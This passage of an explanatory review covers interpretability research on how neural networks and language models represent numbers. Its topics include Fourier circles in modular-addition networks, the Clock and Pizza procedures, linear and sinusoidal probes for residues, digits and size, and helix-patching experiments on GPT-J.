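| 41 | 11 | 35.0° | 0.819 |
| 42 | 3 | 9.6° | 0.986 |
| 52 | 36 | 114.7° | −0.418 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer 8 too high scores about 1.4. Every circle gives each of the 113 numbers its own position, so any one circle is enough to identify the number. The extra circles add a margin for error but no new variable, which fits the reading that the circles form a redundant code.

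It also means that no circle encodes an exact smaller residue, since numbers with the same residue would have to share a position. Two numbers a and b share a position only if k(a − b) is a multiple of 113, which never happens for different inputs because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113.

A probe could easily give the false impression that the network works with residues mod 8. The frequency-14 circle repeats about every 8.07 numbers (113 divided by 14), so numbers with the same residue mod 8 lie close together. The numbers 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 112 fill one arc, 1, 9, 17 and so on up to 105 fill the next, and the eight arcs never overlap. A linear probe could therefore read the residue mod 8 from this circle without error. But the network's sums don't preserve that residue. Both 100 and 20 leave 4 when divided by 8, so adding their residues mod 8 would give 0, but the correct sum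 mod 113 is 7, which has residue 7.

Parity can appear in the same way. In addition mod 113, a circle of frequency 56 has even numbers on one half and odd numbers on the other. The network of Nanda and colleagues doesn't rely on that frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, however, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition mod 23 that used all 11 possible frequencies. Frequency 11 likewise separates even from odd there, so a linear parity probe on that circle would succeed.

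Parity nevertheless doesn't help with addition mod 113. If adding 1 always switched between odd and even, 113 additions would reverse a number's parity, but they lead back to the same number. The sum of two odd numbers isn't always even either, since 111 + 3 = 1. Residues modulo other numbers smaller than 113 don't help for the same reason: 113 is prime, so addition mod 113 has no smaller cycle inside it.

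### Renaming the numbers

The magnitude reading has a more basic problem, which we can see without measuring anything. The period-10 circle had four labellings that preserve addition, and here there are 112. For any number u from 1 to 112, we can rename every number a as u·a mod 113. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers get the same new name. Since ua + ub = u(a + b), every true sum stays true. With u = 14, 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 42 + 70 = 112.

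The network cannot detect that the numbers have been renamed. It receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the slot for that number and 0 everywhere else. These vectors are all equally far apart, so the input doesn't encode that 8 comes after 7. The random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs don't favor any slot either. Training is therefore as likely to produce a renamed copy of a network as the network itself.

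Under the new names for u = 14, the five key frequencies become 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54, though the network's weights haven't changed. The circle that had frequency 14 now has frequency 1, and its numbers run 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, like a number line bent into a ring. If this circle represented size, 8 would have to be next to 0 in size under the old names, and 112 would have to be next to 0 under the new ones.

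By a purely informational standard, the circle still represents a number's size, because anyone who knows which number it is also knows how big it is. But neither the training nor the network's use of the circle favours one ordering over the other 111, so a theory that bases content on use or function doesn't support the size reading here. The same argument rules out parity and residue mod 8, because both change when the numbers are renamed.

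The addition structure survives. A position represents an element of a cycle of 113, together with how it combines with the others. "Residue mod 113" is a fair name for that, though it is partly a convention, because nothing in the network of Nanda and colleagues marks one input as zero. The network has separate weights for inputs and outputs, so we could also add 5 to every input label and 10 to every output label, and all the sums would stay true.

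This argument depends on the one-hot inputs. A language model is trained on text where 17 and 18 appear in different contexts, so we can't rename its numbers freely. We also can't check whether the small network would give 17 and 130 the same position, because it has no input for numbers above 112.

If the names are arbitrary, the frequencies a network ends up with should depend on chance. He et al. found this in their networks. In each neuron, all frequencies grow at first, and the one that comes to dominate usually started out strongest, with input and output phases that already nearly matched. This doesn't explain why training produces Fourier features at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that their usefulness for addition doesn't explain it either, and looks for the answer in the statistics of the training data.

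### Adding angles or adding points

Researchers agree that these networks use circles, but they disagree about whether the networks add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the angle-adding procedure the Clock. It has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which learned attention makes possible. The team also trained networks on addition mod 59 with attention fixed to weight every token equally. This attention can only add or average the two points, and these networks used a different procedure, which the paper calls the Pizza.

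An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, as does the midpoint between 1 and 5, and both pairs sum to 6. The numbers 8 and 10 also sum to 6 on a 12-hour clock, and their midpoint lies towards 9. All the pairs that sum to 6 have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, so a network can find the sum by working out which line a midpoint is on. In general the midpoint is

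cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

It points towards half the sum or in the opposite direction. The neurons here use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and pairs of them can compute absolute values. These values are enough to recover the full sum, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

The weakness is the first factor, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7, the midpoint is at the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is there too, although the sums are 8 and 10. The two procedures therefore predict different scores for a candidate c:

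Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the embedding and comparing the resulting logits with both formulas. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because inputs opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. This is further evidence that the circles form a redundant code. The network with learned attention got every sum right with three circles.

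A second measure, distance irrelevance, ranges from 0, if the right answer's score depends only on the distance between the inputs, to 1, if the distance has no effect. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other network. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one procedure to the other.

Circles are a common solution to modular addition, but networks can solve the task without them. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved it passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and at most about a tenth of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

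The two procedures imply different contents for the state just after attention. In the Clock, that state represents the sum, while in the Pizza it contains both the sum and the distance between the inputs on the circle. That distance affects the logits, but the correct answer doesn't depend on it, and it only makes some sums harder. So if content depends on what a state helps the network do, affecting the output isn't always enough to make something part of the content.

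Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the Pizza geometry. They found that the input to each MLP neuron's ReLU is usually close to cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂). If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency depend only on the sum of the two points, and the input pairs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons keep two separate circles, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the single circle that the Clock requires.

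They first applied this to two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition mod 59 and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. In both transformer designs, these pairs clustered where a and b are equal, as expected if the phases match. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the two transformer designs were 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 from an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side and formed a torus.

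This is strong evidence against two completely separate mechanisms, but the transformers aren't identical. The paper's appendix shows that the designs still differ clearly on another of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input. The distance between them on this measure is about 0.78, and the largest between any two designs is 1.35. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contain a term in a + b before ReLU, so attention does a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

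The results also fit those of Nanda and colleagues, who found the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the MLP's output, after ReLU. In networks with more layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a circle often replaces the disc from the second layer on. The dispute is therefore mostly about how and where the network computes the sum. All sides agree that the output depends on a + b mod p.

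The remaining effect of the distance between inputs also predicts which wrong answers get high scores. He et al. proved that in an idealised version of their network, with all frequencies present and balanced phases, the logits have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 12 mod 23, the right answer is 15 and the false peaks are at 6 and 1. If a network stored numbers as imprecise sizes, the wrong answers with the highest scores would be 14 and 16.

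### Exact and approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only 17 is in both sets.

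For some moduli, a network can do exactly this. In addition mod 66, a circle of frequency 11 has only six positions, with 11 numbers at each, so it encodes the residue mod 6. In addition mod 67, the same frequency gives every number its own position. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18, which share a position mod 66, are now only close together, and a neuron that responds most to 0 responds a little less to each of the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. The numbers 97, 105, 0, 8 and 16 form one at frequency 14 in addition mod 113. On this account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the network combines several frequencies to identify one number.

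McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and found that simple waves fit the first-layer neurons very well in all of them. In networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. A theorem in the paper explains why so few are enough. For modulus 113, it implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of scoring the right answer above every wrong one by a tenth of the right answer's score.

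To compare neurons with different frequencies, they renamed the inputs as in the previous argument, so that every neuron had frequency 1. After that, neurons from Clock, Pizza and MLP networks looked much the same.

However, according to the paper's appendix, any neuron that follows a wave will respond to an approximate coset. For a prime modulus, the account therefore adds little to saying that neurons respond to neighbouring points on a circle, and it doesn't make residue mod 8 part of the content at frequency 14.

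The residue reading has more support for composite moduli. With modulus 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, although a network often learned only one of these, alongside several that did not. Such a network still encodes an exact smaller residue, which is compatible with addition mod 66. Whether "residue mod 6" is a correct reading can therefore depend on the modulus the researchers chose.

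### Multiplication in the right order

These analyses all look for waves along the order in which addition arranges the numbers. For a different task, that order can hide the structure. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 mod 113. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen got the same result with the usual Fourier transform. None of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its strength at a single frequency.

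Nguyen then reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 mod 113, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent. For example, 9 is 3² and 17 is 3⁵, because 243 leaves 17 when divided by 113. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 9 × 17 is 3⁷, which is 40. With the numbers in this order, 496 of the 512 neurons passed the 85% threshold, and the embedding had only four key frequencies: 2, 8, 47 and 56. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread over frequencies and approaches 1 as a few dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58.

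With the same weights, the embedding looks like an unstructured list of 112 symbols in the usual order and like a representation of exponents in the new one. The network seems to add these exponents as the earlier networks added numbers. Nguyen's evidence comes from frequency spectra and fits to neurons, without ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the case that the network uses these waves is less complete. About 80% of the networks trained from other random starting points showed the same structure.

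There are 112 exponents, and 112, unlike 113, isn't prime, so some of these circles do encode exact smaller residues. The frequency-8 circle has 14 positions, each with eight numbers. The frequency-56 circle has only two positions, one for even exponents and one for odd. It does encode parity, but of the exponent rather than the number. For example, 2 and 7 share a position because both have even exponents, although 2 is even and 7 is odd. A number has an even exponent exactly when it is a square mod 113. The number 7 is a square because 32² = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 113.

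This parity also stays the same under renaming. Replacing 3 with another suitable base changes most of the exponents but never turns an even exponent into an odd one. "Square or non-square" therefore passes the renaming test that parity failed in the addition network.

Even when researchers fully understand a task's mathematics, they can disagree about how a network performs it. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine permutations, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. They concluded that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices, a method that includes the Clock's rotations as a special case. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up but found that the input to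 almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to place 5. Fits to the logits can't easily separate the two accounts, because any function that depends only on where one object goes is also a combination of a constant and entries from one of those matrix families. The values inside individual neurons support the coset account. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained also had at least two neurons that tracked whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. Two odd permutations always combine into an even one, so representing parity can help a network with this task, unlike with addition mod 113.

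## Measure the periods and decode residues, digits and size

Unlike a modular-addition network, a language model trained on ordinary text has no modulus chosen by its designer, so researchers first have to measure which periods its number activations contain. They can then train probes to test whether remainders, digits and sizes can be decoded from those activations.

### Taking a Fourier spectrum

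A Fourier spectrum shows how strongly a series of activations repeats at each period. Take the activations e(0), e(1), …, e(N − 1) for N consecutive numbers. For each whole number k, the discrete Fourier transform compares them with a wave that completes k cycles over the series:

F_k = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πikn/N)

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine of period N/k. If the activations rise and fall with that period, the terms add up, and otherwise they mostly cancel. The squared length of F_k is the power at that period, and a peak is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

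The transform only uses waves that complete a whole number of cycles across the N numbers, so N determines which periods it can measure exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark took GPT-J's activations after its first layer for 360 numbers and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. With 361 numbers, the period-2 peak disappeared. Adding one number cannot change how the model represents the others, so the measurement must have caused the difference.

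A pattern of period 2 completes 180 cycles in 360 numbers but 180.5 cycles in 361. The nearest available wave completes 180 cycles and has a period of about 2.006. It starts in step with the alternation of even and odd numbers, but by the end it is half a cycle out, and much of the sum cancels. Half a cycle is the largest mismatch there can be. The other two periods hardly suffer:

| Period | Cycles in 360 numbers | Cycles in 361 numbers | Height left at the nearest wave with 361 |
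|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 36.1 | 98% |
| 5 | 72 | 72.2 | 94% |
| 2 | 180 | 180.5 | 64% |

The lost power leaks into other frequencies. Period 2 was among the weakest components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to GPT-J, so losing a third of its height may have hidden it in the background. They call this sensitivity a limitation and treat the spectrum as preliminary. Fu and colleagues used the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 divide 1,000 evenly, so this range captures them exactly, but it blurs periods such as 3 and 7.

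Long periods are harder to interpret. The transform treats the series as if it repeated after the last number, so a steadily growing size looks like a sawtooth, and most of a sawtooth's power is at the longest periods. A sudden step has a similar effect, and the first principal component of GPT-J's activations jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. With 360 numbers, the available periods closest to 100 are 90 and 120. High power at these periods could come from a circle, a size scale, or a difference between two-digit and three-digit numbers.

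Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 can all come from a single feature. For example, a series that is 1 at every multiple of ten and 0 everywhere else has equally high peaks in its spectrum at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. It has a peak at period 2 even though its value is 0 for both 17 and 18, so you can't use it to tell which of them is odd.

### Peaks without readable residues

Fu and colleagues prove that a peak doesn't guarantee a readable residue. Their theorem uses the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). Divided by N, this total is the average squared distance between the averages of the T residue classes and the overall average. If the total is zero, all the class averages are equal, and the first part of the theorem is that no linear probe can then beat chance.

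A linear probe can completely separate even and odd numbers only if the spectrum has a peak at period 2, because complete separation would put the averages of the two classes on opposite sides of the probe's boundary. Partial decoding doesn't require that peak. A circle of period 10 has no power at period 2, yet a linear probe can still get 60% of parities right on it.

The embeddings e(n) = A·r + B·m from the earlier example, in which r is the last digit and m the number of full tens, show that even a very high peak at period 10 isn't sufficient for a linear classifier to read the last digit. A alone sets the height of the peak, and B determines whether the digits mix. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43, and nine cuts separate all ten digits. With A = 5 and B = 50, the numbers 0 to 9 lie between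 0 and 45, the numbers 10 to 19 lie between 50 and 95, and so on, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier can only divide the line into ten intervals, one per digit, so it gets at most 10.9% right. Every number still has its own position, so a more flexible decoder could recover the last digit.

The same gap appears in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, then fitted linear probes to their number embeddings. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on a transformer scored 96 for parity and 85 for residue mod 10, which correspond to about 98% and 87% correct answers. Probes on Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, had a higher peak at period 10 than the transformer,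 but its probes scored at chance on every modulus. In its embeddings, the differences between last digits are hard to detect among the much larger differences between numbers with the same last digit. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on to the next layer as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 for parity and 39 for mod 10.

The transformer's score for residue mod 5 was only 63.5, or about 71% of answers right. Reducing the mod-10 probe's answers mod 5 would give a better score, since the last digit determines the residue mod 5. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a residue is, as well as whether the embedding contains it.

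### Do the peaks only reflect how often people write each number?

Fu and colleagues tested the text-statistics reading by changing the training text. In the most drastic of several versions, they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs in the whole collection. This preserves each number's frequency but destroys its connection to the surrounding words and numbers.

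| Training text | What the model could no longer learn from | Mod-10 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to each other | Longer series of numbers | 77.2 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | Distant text | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible to each other | All but pairs of numbers | 53.0 |
| No two numbers visible to each other | Other numbers | 45.0 |
| Context cut to two tokens | All but the neighbouring token | 40.6 |
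| Numbers swapped in from other documents | The words that belong with each number | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random by frequency | Everything except frequency | Chance |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, including the last. How often each number occurs is therefore enough to produce the peaks. The LSTM's embeddings may reflect nothing more, since their spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts. These networks use the same embedding to read a token and to score it as a possible next token. A common number needs a higher score in most contexts, so storing its frequency in the embedding would help prediction.

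But frequency doesn't explain the readable residues. The transformer learned those from how numbers occur together with words and with other numbers, and no single source of evidence accounted for all of them. When the researchers trained two of the transformers further on addition, the one that had seen the original text learned faster than the one that had seen randomly redrawn numbers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the residues, because redrawing the numbers also removed the text's other information about them.

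Some periodic features develop without any human text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three. Each output token is then a sum mod 1,000, apart from a possible carry. The spectrum of the embeddings developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes for the residues scored almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, the spectrum varied with the random starting point and the probes scored near chance. With sums written in base 15, probes could read the residues mod 3, 5 and 15. These periods fit the base, since a number's last digit in base 15 is its residue mod 15, and people's preference for round decimal numbers can't explain them. The probes failed in base 16, which the paper attributes to the fact that 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of two smaller numbers with no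 common factor.

Text statistics may well explain the spectrum in the LSTM and in the networks trained on redrawn numbers, but they explain at most part of it in the transformers with separated residue classes.

### Reading digits

A residue probe for mod 10 can decode only the last digit. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tried to decode every digit. They ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the numbers up to 2,000, using 1,800 to train their probes and 200 to test them. For each digit place, they trained a linear map with two outputs to send the activation to the digit's position on a circle of ten points. They trained similar probes for other bases, using a circle of b points for base b.

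In base 10, the probes got every digit of a number right in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. Numbers up to 2,000 have at most three digits in base 14, but accuracy there was only 6%, so having fewer digits to get right didn't help much. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. The base-10 probes were trained only on numerals but also worked to some extent on number words, with accuracy peaking at 68.6% for "zero" to "fifty" in Llama.

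Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama's gives each number up to 999 its own token. The two models score similarly, which suggests that the digit pattern doesn't depend on having a separate token for each digit.

Levy and Geva had expected Llama to represent numbers by their digits because of the mistakes it makes. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit. They also asked it which was larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. If it compared imprecise sizes, it should have been wrong most often when the units differed, as in 121 and 122. But it was wrong most often when the hundreds differed (8%), compared with 6% for the units and 3% for the tens.

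In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of wrong numerical answers to two-number sums were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. These errors are evidence against a pure size scale, but they don't distinguish digits from residues. An error of 10 changes the tens digit and leaves the units digit correct. It also leaves the answer's position correct on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 and shifts it by 36 degrees on the period-100 circle, so a model with exact small circles and an imprecise large one would make the same errors.

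Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model printed exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable push along a size direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles influence the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that, with a success rate this low, the model may also hold other copies of the number.

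### Reading size

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) provides the main evidence for a size scale. They gave LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. Predicted and true values correlated strongly at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer did no better than the linear ones, and probes trained to predict a random number of the same length did worse.

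Over such a wide range, a probe that could only count digits would still get a high correlation, because the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm in this dataset. The predictions from LLaMA-2 7B's first layer clustered by number length, and they followed the value more closely only in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues therefore also counted how often a prediction was within 1% of the true value, which was less than half the time at every layer.

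Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same weakness in GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 99. They fitted a line to the activations with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, but on that range this still allows a typical error of about 1.6, which is too large for exact sums. When they added numbers by their positions on the line, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. The line is precise enough to show which of two numbers is larger when they are far apart, but GPT-J must have something more precise for addition.

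Zhu and colleagues also show that a probe can read a value from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that value. Mistral reads 5678 one digit at a time, and at the 6 a probe can read the value so far, 56. The researchers replaced the activation at the 6 with the one from the same position in 9999, where the value so far is 99. If the model used that value, it should have treated the number as 9978. Instead, its answer to 5678 + 1234 rose from 6912 to 7212, as if only the 6 had changed to a 9, making the number 5978. A probe could also read the value at later words in the prompt, where replacing the activation had almost no effect on the answer.

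Pushing the activations along the size direction at the last token made the answer larger in up to 73% of cases. But Zhu and colleagues counted any larger answer as a success, and a higher leading digit would also make the answer larger.

### Reading the whole number

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that the line and the single large circle failed to recover exact numbers because of the probes, not because the models store numbers imprecisely. They studied the input embeddings of 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so an ordinary classifier trained without it cannot learn to output "42".

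Their sinusoidal probe avoids this problem by giving every candidate number a fixed set of sines and cosines at many periods. It learns to match embeddings to these waves and picks the candidate that fits best. Since the waves for 42 are known in advance, the probe can identify 42 without having trained on it. It identified unseen numbers almost perfectly in nearly every model and consistently outperformed probes for value, the logarithm of value or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings.

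Many waves combined can therefore be precise even though a single large circle is not, which fits Goodfire's guess that the small circles make up for the imprecision of the large ones. The probe's result doesn't show which of size, digits and residues the waves represent, because the probe outputs the number itself, which determines all three.

This probe misreads individual tokens rather than reading consistently too high or too low. In the smallest Llama model, it misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Misread numbers don't explain most arithmetic errors, though. They were involved in 41% of OLMo 2 13B's addition errors but in none of Llama 3 8B's subtraction errors. OLMo 2 32B is an exception. The sinusoidal probe did badly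 on it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without embeddings of this form.

Members of the same team later studied how models represent numbers across layers in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). They put numbers into word problems, dates, medical codes and recipes, and decoded them with over 90% accuracy in most of their tests on six models. The way the models represent numbers changes little between the middle layers. A probe trained on all layers but one decoded numbers from the remaining layer with 95% to 100% accuracy, except at the first and last layers.

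They also used the probes to look for the source of errors in Llama 3.2 3B. In 94.4% of its wrong divisions, 56.8% of its wrong subtractions and 26.3% of its wrong multiplications, the probes found the correct answer inside the model. These percentages may overstate how often the model contained the answer, because a search through many layers can find the right number by chance. Removing layers gave better evidence. Three layers often seemed to make a correct division result wrong, and deleting any one of them reduced division errors by 27% to 64%.

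### Quantities and strings

Researchers can also compare interpretations by checking which numbers a model rates as similar. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then compared the ratings with two distance measures.

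The numerical distance is nearly 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 100 and 200. This follows human psychology. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) recounts that people decide faster that 2 is larger than 1 than that 9 is larger than 8. The string distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one numeral into the other, so 100 and 200 are one step apart. The prompts presented the numbers in three ways: without a label, as integers with the programming label int(), and as text with the label str().

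| Prompt | Variation explained by both distances | By numerical distance alone | By string distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The separate shares add up to more than the joint one because numerical and string distance overlap. For example, 412 and 413 are close both as numbers and as strings. The labels changed the relative influence of the two distances but never eliminated either. An unfamiliar notation changed it further. For Llama 3.1 70B, numerical distance explained 78% of the variation in base 10 but only 34% in base 4, while string distance's share rose from 11% to 37%.

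Linear probes could also decode both distances from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The output of a probe trained on numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance, and the output of one trained on string distance correlated at 0.65 with string distance. The probes did not fully separate the two distances, since the string probe's output also correlated at 0.53 with numerical distance.

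The mixture can cause wrong decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked models questions such as which test tube had the concentration closest to 785 parts per million, one with 685 or one with 791. Llama 3.1 8B picked the option with the more similar digits, like 685, in 37% of such cases, and GPT-4o did so in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47% and 0.41%.

This result would be expected whether the model represents numbers as strings or on circles. The numbers 685 and 785 differ by 100, so, like 17 and 117, they have the same position on all four circles of the number helix. All the three-digit problems have this property, because the researchers always made the misleading option by lowering the first digit by one. Pairs such as 78 and 785 would be a better test, because they are one deletion apart as strings but have different last digits and residues mod 100.

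### One activation, several contents

The probes for parity, last digit, size and the whole number all succeed on some of the same models, and these results are compatible. If an activation lies exactly on the number helix, it equals C · B(n). A linear probe can then undo C and recover each component of B(n), as long as C maps the components to independent directions. One component gives the size, another gives parity, and the period-5 and period-10 pairs give the residues. All the probes would then succeed, whichever component the model uses for a given task.

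A successful probe therefore can't rule out other interpretations, while a failed probe can count against the interpretation it tested, but only for the format it could detect. The failed probe of the LSTM shows that the last digit can't be read linearly from its embeddings. Levy and Geva's failure to read whole numbers from a single circle didn't show that the exact number was missing, as the sinusoidal probes later showed.

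Making a value decodable doesn't guarantee that the model will use it properly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. The last digits of both inputs could be decoded where the model gives its answer, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent there. Additional training made the sum's last digit decodable, yet accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

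Probes can also read more residues from larger models. Fu and colleagues probed eight published models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and all of them scored above 98 for residues mod 2, 5 and 10. For residues mod 3, the score was at chance in GPT-2, 34 in Llama 3.2 1B, 74 in Llama 3.2 3B and 99.8 in Llama 3 8B. DeepSeek-V3 also reached 84 for mod 7 and 92 for mod 9. The last digit gives no information about a number's residue mod 3, and a linear probe couldn't read that residue from the usual number helix, which consists of a line and circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The embeddings of Llama 3 8B must therefore contain other periodic structure.

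## Fit a number helix and put it in place of the model's own activations

Probes show what can be read from a number's activation. To test what a model uses, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the activations, replaced a number's activation with its point on the helix, and measured how well this restored the correct answer. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction before the sum, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models represent every number up to 198 as a single token, so they don't have to write answers digit by digit. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

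### The fit and the alternatives to it

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit a separate helix at each layer. They take the activations on the token for the first number, a, reduce them to 100 principal components, fit the line and the four circles to those, and convert the result back to the model's full 4,096 dimensions. The computed point for 17 therefore includes only what varies with the line or with one of the four periods, and leaves out everything else about the token "17". Only eight of the formula's nine entries affect the fit, because the sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number.

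The patching goes like this. GPT-J gets 17 + 25 right, and the experimenter runs it on 64 + 25 instead. At one layer, the computed point for 17 replaces the activation on the token 64. The effect is the rise in the logit of 42, the answer to the original sum:

effect = logit of 42 with the patch − logit of 42 without it

Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this over 100 pairs of prompts. They compared the real activation for 17 with four substitutes: its first nine principal components, the helix, the circles without the linear term, and a polynomial in a with terms up to a⁹.

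The polynomial is the closest of these fits to a pure size scale. A degree-nine polynomial has at most eight turning points, while a wave of period 10 has about 20 between 0 and 99, so the polynomial can fit a size scale that bends a few times but not the last digit or parity. The principal components provide a comparison that assumes nothing about what the activations represent.

### Six tasks

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the comparison on five more tasks. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J. The sign // stands for division without the remainder, so 17 // 5 is 3.

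| Task | Polynomial | Circles only | Helix | Nine principal components | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3.09 | 6.83 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 2.93 | 6.52 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a // 5 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 (even a) | 4.84 | 4.85 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, x = | 2.98 | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

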